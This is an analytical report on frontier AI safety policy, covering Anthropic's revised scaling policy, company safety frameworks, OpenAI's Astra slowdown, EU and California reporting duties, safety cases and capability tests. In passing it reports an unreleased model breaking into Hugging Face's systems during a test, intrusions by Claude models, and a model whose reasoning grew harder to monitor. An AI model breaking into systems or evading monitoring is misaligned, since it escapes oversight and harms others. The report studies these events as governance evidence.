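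Karnofsky concludes from this record that public safety goals should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if the company is unlikely to regret working on it instead of something else. The jailbreak goal was ambitious and proved achievable. One reading of the ASL-3 security goal was achievable but not very ambitious, and the other was ambitious but unrealistic. Protection against state-backed attackers was not close to achievable in the time available.

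Karnofsky's rule makes sense for a company choosing its next project, but an achievable goal may still leave the risk unacceptably high. Earlier versions of the policy were meant to base the required safeguards on the size of the danger, and his rule drops that aim for any one company acting alone.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests produced ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. For the last reason, it cites the research organization RAND, which says that its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible." Williams and Freund describe the main justification as a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead,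 and Anthropic argues that it would then lose the ability to do safety research.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Implied pause in development and deployment, with an escape clause | No implied pause |
| Protection of weights from state-level attackers | Company commitment for a later level | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards specified in advance | For two levels beyond current capabilities | For the next level only |
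| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher, then one that dramatically speeds up progress | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Public safety goals | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular public report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
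| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force |

Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significant extra risk. They must also explain why Anthropic is going ahead with development and release. Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk others already create, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

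Anthropic's step toward outside review is limited. An independent reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model is "highly capable," which roughly means that it could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security. Anthropic acknowledged that none of its models required a review in February 2026, though it was already running pilots. Karnofsky defends waiting until models are this capable by pointing out that reviewers would see very sensitive information and that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews.

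Some of the Roadmap's goals are more demanding than others. One is to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had met this goal if it published the comparison. Another is to launch "moonshot" projects in information security, which Anthropic could meet by starting a few.

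Version 3.0 also leaves out cyber operations, which earlier versions listed as a capability under "active assessment." Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have considered such operations likely to cause a catastrophe. The omission looks awkward after the four intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Critics argue that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. On this view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came, and the policy left that condition out. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others object that people chose jobs or supported the company on that understanding. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy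 to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

Anthropic's policy was always weaker than the impression it gave. Williams and Freund trace the escape clause back to the original version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version greatly widened the clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anyone who read the clause closely could have seen that the pause depended on competitors. But Anthropic had also called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few people would expect that commitment to include an exception for when other developers did so first.

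Karnofsky replies that Anthropic cannot change the policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. The policy was hard to change, although all the resistance came from inside the company. He also argues that a rigid promise about an uncertain future can force a company to do something useless or harmful, and he thinks it is better to admit the problem early than to abandon the policy when it requires a pause.

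Most importantly, he claims that the threat of a pause was never the main source of the policy's power. In his experience, people acted because everyone at the company knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, and missing it would be embarrassing. If he is right, version 3.0 loses little, since the Roadmap keeps the public goals. But the loss is large if people worked on the classifiers because Anthropic could not otherwise launch its next model. We can't tell from the ASL-3 episode which explanation is right, because both pressures were present.

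Anthropic concluded that it had failed to persuade governments and competitors with its thresholds. Some critics also think that it barely tried, and that a public sacrifice such as a pause might have done more. Karnofsky expects that a unilateral pause in the current climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Neither side has evidence from an actual case.

Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers writing in a personal capacity, first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, then became more favorable. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the commitment and add other measures. They prefer the third option. They already thought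 Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw less to lose from the change than other critics did.

Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a Risk Report will not cause the outcry that breaking a promise would. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund propose some additions that would be fairly easy to adopt, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability.

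The new laws would probably not have prevented the revision. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. So a developer can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put a narrower set in the one that California's attorney general enforces.

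### What the other frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider."

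| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

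The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A framework that combined the best existing treatment of every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what competitors have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75%.

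Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which is the area that matters most for the if-then rule. All 12 scored below 25%, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has set its thresholds and safeguards at the right level. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but companies are clearer about who makes that decision than about what would lead them to decide against it.

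These scores rate only what companies write, so a company can score well while ignoring its promises, and a careful company can score badly because it wrote little. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for describing a process without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. Their ranking puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, whose ratings also cover areas such as safety research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

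xAI shows how far text and conduct can diverge. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds were gone. The timing does not prove that Grok 4 was the reason, but a threshold that disappears after a model passes it cannot have constrained that model.

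Six other companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had published none when Stelling and colleagues did their study. One of them, Mistral, has since signed the EU's Code, so it has to write a framework for any model in the frontier tier. A legal duty probably adds more at a company like Mistral than at Anthropic or OpenAI, which had frameworks in 2023.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

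The clearest case of a framework affecting a decision came in August 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development.

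OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026).

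The framework was only one cause of the slowdown. Shortly before, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) links that pause to the break-in, not to the threshold. The company also held back its largest training run until August 28 while it raised the security standards for its training environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to both the break-in and the threshold. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after the break-in whatever its framework required.

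The threshold prompted some of OpenAI's actions. The company paused work on Astra and widened its monitoring within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, and the break-in did not involve Astra. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and planned to release Astra soon, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

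OpenAI's safety framework gave it an easier option than adding safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a Critical model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Before that revision, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI did not cite the competitor clause in its announcements about Astra, and relied on new safeguards instead.

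The episode counts against a strong version of Karnofsky's worry about distorted assessments. OpenAI accepted a costly slowdown when preliminary evidence could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and after further tests it declared that Astra had reached it. The episode also fits Karnofsky's rule about achievable goals, because the required safeguards took only weeks to build and the company could expect to release the model afterward. It is much less certain that OpenAI would make the same decision if it faced a two-year pause.

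OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It used almost the same phrase when it cleared Astra for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the framework's safeguard sections do not specify how sure the company has to be, and concluded that the promise "isn't much of a commitment."

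Like Anthropic, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as its models approached the top thresholds. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI announced that day were stricter than its earlier practice. They included monitoring training with roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being checked, and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The people who apply the framework may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI disputes the report.

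## Do required reports and records make models safer?

Besides frameworks, the EU and California require developers to document what they tested, what they found and why they chose to release a model. Each document covers a single model or time period.

A required report or record can reduce risk in three ways. Writing it may show the developer a gap in its safeguards. Publishing it lets outsiders check the developer's claims. Penalties for false statements give the developer a reason to make sure those claims are true. How well each of these works depends on who writes the document, who reads it and what readers can do in response.

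### Who reads the documents

| Document | Reader | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form (EU) | The AI Office and companies building on the model, on request | Judge whether the model suits a use, or belongs in the frontier tier |
| Model Report (EU) | The AI Office, at release | Ask for more, test the model, request corrective measures |
| Transparency report, often part of a system card (California) | Anyone | Compare it with the framework, criticize, complain to the attorney general |
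| Summaries of internal-use risk (California) | A few staff at the Office of Emergency Services | The statute does not specify |
| Ten-year records (EU) | The AI Office, on request | Reconstruct what the developer knew and decided |

The Model Documentation Form has the least to do with catastrophic risk. It comes from the Code's transparency chapter and applies to all general-purpose models except free and open-source ones below the frontier tier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training data, and the energy and computing power used. A company that builds a product on the model can ask for this information and should normally get it within 14 days, which may keep the company from using the model in ways the developer never intended. The computing figure could help the AI Office spot a frontier model, but the rest of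 the form has little bearing on weapons or loss of control.

The Model Report is far more useful. In it, a signatory must explain why it judges the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can show a reader that a low score understates the model's ability because the model refused the task or had a broken tool.

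The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Since August 2026 it has also been able to act on the report. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

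California instead gives the public a summary. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic items with a new model, including the developer's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. None of these seems likely to prevent a catastrophe. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction. A system card, the report that leading developers usually publish with a new model anyway, counts as compliance if it contains all this. The duty therefore adds little for a company that already publishes thorough system cards.

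The confidential summaries of internal-use risk could matter more, since models can do damage before release, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did. But the statute does not clearly require anyone to read these summaries. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and lets the office pass those reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It has no matching clauses for the internal-use summaries, and only requires the office to protect them and show them to staff with a specific need to know. An official who read an alarming summary could presumably call the company.

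An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but a later amendment removed them from the disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly. There is a good argument for keeping them secret, because a detailed account of how an unreleased model could evade its controls might help an attacker. But if the public can't read the assessments, they need to go to an official who can act on them.

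### What developers learn from writing

The best evidence that writing reports is itself useful comes from Anthropic. When the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it prepared a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found the exercise helpful because the writers had to gather information from across the company in one place. This made it much easier for them to see where the biggest weaknesses remained and which parts of the argument mattered most.

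The report continued to affect decisions after Anthropic published it. Staff regularly had to decide whether to exempt a customer from the classifiers or change how the classifiers worked. Karnofsky recalls people often pointing out that they would have to explain any such change in the report's next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would raise risk, though it didn't rule out any particular one.

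Karnofsky doesn't name a weakness found through the writing or a fix that followed, so his account is better evidence for *d*, the chance of noticing a flaw, than for *a*, the chance of acting on it. He is also judging a document he helped write. His point about exemptions is more persuasive because he saw what it describes many times, in decisions where the company had a commercial reason to give way.

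That second benefit depends on developers updating their reports. The Code normally requires signatories to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months and explain what changed. California requires a new transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so a developer that loosened a filter on an existing model might never have to explain the change unless it broke a promise in its framework.

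Who writes the report probably matters too. Anthropic's report was useful because people who worked on the safeguards had to defend them. Engineers learn much less when a compliance team or law firm drafts the report from old documents. Regulators can't easily tell which of these happened, because the finished reports may look the same.

Medical researchers have tested something similar on a large scale. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a study of a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they had given antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. If the checklist caused the whole drop in deaths, it saved about one life per 140 operations.

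Ontario then adopted checklists across the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed. Almost all the hospitals reported very high use of the checklist.

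These results don't flatly contradict each other. Ontario's patients were less likely to die to begin with, and its data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a slight rise. The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. The eight hospitals in the first study had also chosen to take part, and they had training and a local team pushing the change, while many in Ontario were meeting a requirement. Someone can fill in the form after an operation and record perfect compliance even if the surgical team never paused.

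Later results from South Carolina fit this explanation. Fourteen hospitals there completed a voluntary program that helped them put the checklist into practice, and their death rate ended up 22% lower than that of the state's other hospitals. Because these hospitals volunteered, they may have been improving anyway. The Ontario study is probably the better guide for AI reports, since most developers will write them because a law requires it. Some may not get the benefit Karnofsky describes.

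### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what a safety case for a frontier model might look like. The Code doesn't use the term, but its Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable, is close to a safety case.

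The loss of a British Nimrod patrol plane is the standard warning about safety cases. In September 2006 the plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The design flaw that allowed this was decades old, and the Nimrod's recent safety case should have caught it but didn't.

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case, a long official account of its dangers, had assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, let the document through, and none of the three organizations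 repaired the flaw in the aircraft. The safety case may have been worse than nothing, because it gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases may be becoming another example of it. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineering decisions throughout development make a plane safe and test flights are only part of the evidence. The equivalent decisions for an AI model would include changing its training data to limit what it learns about weapons.

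They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published sketch, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. A model's failure on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test was hard enough and the model was trying. A safety case should state assumptions like these so that readers can challenge them.

The aviation comparison is limited because engineers can calculate the load a wing will bear, but nobody can yet predict from a training recipe whether a model will deceive its developer. A safety case covering all of development would document more decisions but might not add much knowledge. For some risks, testing the finished model may be the best available basis for confidence, even if it is a poor one. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data better supports Feakins and colleagues' argument,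 because developers have to do it before they have a finished model to test.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, so his criticism applies only to bad ones. That is true as a definition, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a proper one. A company with a launch date has a strong interest in concluding that its model is safe, and writing a document to support that conclusion gives it an opportunity to find reasons for it.

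Karnofsky expects Anthropic's newer Risk Reports to make honesty easier than safety cases do, because a safety case starts from the premise that the company has met a standard, while a Risk Report only has to describe the risk. However, the company still chooses what to include, and outside review of these reports has barely begun. The Code leans toward the safety case approach. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so every Model Report for a released model has the same conclusion. The most valuable part may be the required list of conditions that would overturn that conclusion, since it gives the AI Office something specific to watch for.

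More documents would not have saved the Nimrod, and producing them can take time from more useful work. In a 2018 study, Rae, Provan and colleagues attribute some safety clutter to duplication and some to applying the same procedure even where it serves no purpose. AI developers already face both problems. The same test results may go into a system card and a Model Report, and the staff who run the tests may have to explain them each time. The requirement to list supported languages applies to every frontier model, whether or not anyone needs the list. California avoids some duplication by accepting system cards, and merging more documents could save further effort.

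### What outsiders have found in published reports

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used OpenAI's own documents to accuse it of breaking its framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) covered a new coding model, the first the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards on models at that level against risks such as deception and sabotage of safety research, but the Midas Project found no sign of those safeguards.

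Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him, though he was not a neutral party because Encode had sponsored SB 53.

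The complaint shows that publication can work as a check. Outsiders could compare the framework with the report on the model only because both were public. OpenAI's defense is also weaker because it appeared in the same report as the release, and a company that finds its rule unclear can fix the wording before then. But the case doesn't show that anyone became safer. OpenAI maintained that it had complied, and Nolan reported no added safeguard. The report raised *d* but had no visible effect on *a*.

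Martino Lena read the GPT-6 Astra system card and found judgment calls but no broken promise. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This may overstate how dangerous the model is, which is a safer mistake than understating it. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning.

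She argues that developers can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little about choices like these. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such choices, so that officials could compare companies. The list would make reports easier to compare, but it would also give developers another form to complete, and it would be worth having only if the AI Office challenged the choices it found. Both of her examples come from a document that OpenAI had already published, so a patient reader can find some of these choices without the list.

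In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published their dangerous-capability results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in the safety case sketches. A summary requirement does not fix this, because a summary of results can leave out the argument entirely.

Outsiders can't check a report until it is published, and developers have released models without one ready. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had no report ready when it released Grok 4 in July. SB 53 has probably improved matters, since a large developer must now publish its report by the time it releases a frontier model to outside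 users. The improvement is easy to verify but limited to timing.

The broadest measure of disclosure fell before California's law took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) scores the main developers out of 100, with one point for each item of information a company discloses. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

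Much of that drop may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. It also scored 13 companies, four of them new to the index (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). But these changes can't explain why some companies fell so much further than the average. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to care about openness, with little pressure from industry-wide incentives. If so, a legal duty could make companies more open.

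Signatories of the Code scored above the average as a group, but this is weak evidence for the Code, which was only a few months old. Open companies may have been more willing to sign. Mistral signed the whole Code and still scored 18. Most frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and Klyman suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

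The index is also a poor guide to safety. IBM came first, but it doesn't build the most dangerous models, and a company can gain points for disclosing things unrelated to catastrophic risk. The more relevant finding is that companies tend to disclose the results of their risk evaluations but say too little about methods, seldom involve third parties, and give outsiders too little information to reproduce the results. Readers would need those details to catch a mistake.

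### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for violating its framework and for making false statements about following it, but only the rule on statements has a good-faith exception. If OpenAI had honestly and reasonably misread its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it could avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but might still owe one for the violation itself.

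No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. The office may be enforcing the law privately, and a law can deter people without a court case. But other developers can't learn from a decision they never see, and they still don't know how a court would treat an ambiguous promise.

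The fines are small for companies of this size. The California Assembly's list of amendments includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, along with the good-faith exception. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million under the EU's 3% cap, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. If the developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a single violation in California would carry an expected fine of at most $100,000, and delaying a major release by a day could easily cost more than that.

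A company that makes a false statement could face lawsuits as well as a fine, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. After an accident, victims might sue and use a misleading report as evidence. The company would also face bad publicity, and Karnofsky's account suggests that people inside these companies take public embarrassment seriously.

Stronger penalties could make the documents worse. A company that faces a large fine for every wrong sentence has a reason to write fewer and vaguer ones. The good-faith exception helps because it protects honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. Precise promises in a framework have no similar protection, and they are easier to break than vague ones. A developer might well conclude from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that ambiguity was useful.

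Someone also has to discover that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to do this and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, view the law more favorably and describe its approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while the government verifies them. But they too say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models. For now, the state relies much more on companies' disclosures than on its own checks.

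Old records can help prove what a developer knew. Under the Code, signatories must keep descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years after release. They must also track key risk management decisions, though they need not gather everything in one place until the AI Office asks. Storing these records prevents no accidents, and most may never be read, but it costs little, and investigators after a disaster will want to know which warnings the company had and who decided to go ahead. California's equivalent is narrower, requiring a developer that redacts a published document to keep the missing text for five years.

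## Do dangerous-capability tests change release decisions?

Many of the results in these documents come from dangerous-capability evaluations, such as tests of how much a model could help with a biological or cyber attack. Such a test lowers risk only if a bad result would change what the developer does. Test results have changed developers' decisions several times since 2025. For example, they led Anthropic to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

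### How such a test is built

Evaluators start by describing how a model could contribute to harm. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model gives significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators choose a proxy, a safer task that requires many of the same skills. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons experience up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

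Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, because a determined attacker may work harder than a casual tester to do so. Anthropic gave search and research tools to a "helpful-only" version of Mythos, which lacks the usual safeguards and so rarely refuses. In automated tests, its staff also studied the model's failures, rewrote their prompts and reported the best score from any version.

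A score means little unless it is compared with what people can do without the model. The improvement over that baseline is called uplift. Six biologists wrote the protocol with only the internet, ten had help from the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had help from Mythos. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The Mythos group averaged 4.3, significantly better than the internet-only group but far from meeting the threshold. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. The groups were small, so these averages are noisy. In an earlier trial, biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

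The last part is a decision rule, such as the if-then promises in safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the danger threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

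Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 safeguards, which the company had begun preparing earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but that the company expected models to come closer to the threshold soon.

The evidence on Opus 4 was suggestive. Anthropic had found in trials that its models noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) list this result among the reasons for the stricter safeguards, but also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

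Anthropic announced the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them, because its policy called for them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 standard, according to the system card that covers both models. This difference suggests that Anthropic's assessment of each model influenced which safeguards it applied.

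The tests probably affected when Anthropic introduced the safeguards more than whether it did, since it was already building them. The effect on timing still matters because, without a test, the company would have had little basis for choosing which model should first get filters that sometimes block harmless requests.

The other precautionary releases of 2025 that Bengio and colleagues describe were also prompted by concern that models could help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July, and Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning in August. A year later, OpenAI delayed Astra as a similar precaution against cybersecurity risks. Unlike in the earlier cases, later tests confirmed the danger.

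### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried enough by early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

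Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release Mythos generally. Instead, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organizations to find and fix flaws in important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. One of the flaws Mythos had already found was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

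A footnote in the model's system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety framework. The decision was one of the most consequential responses to a capability test so far, yet the policy did not require it. Version 3.0, adopted less than two months earlier, had dropped cyber operations from its list, so a law that only made Anthropic follow the policy would not have forced the restriction. The episode is good evidence that tests can change decisions, but it gives little reason to think that written thresholds are necessary for this.

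Some security experts thought the reaction was excessive. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, considered Mythos a real technical advance but thought nobody yet knew how its abilities would translate into actual attacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing code to exploit them.

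Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks where both scored near the maximum.

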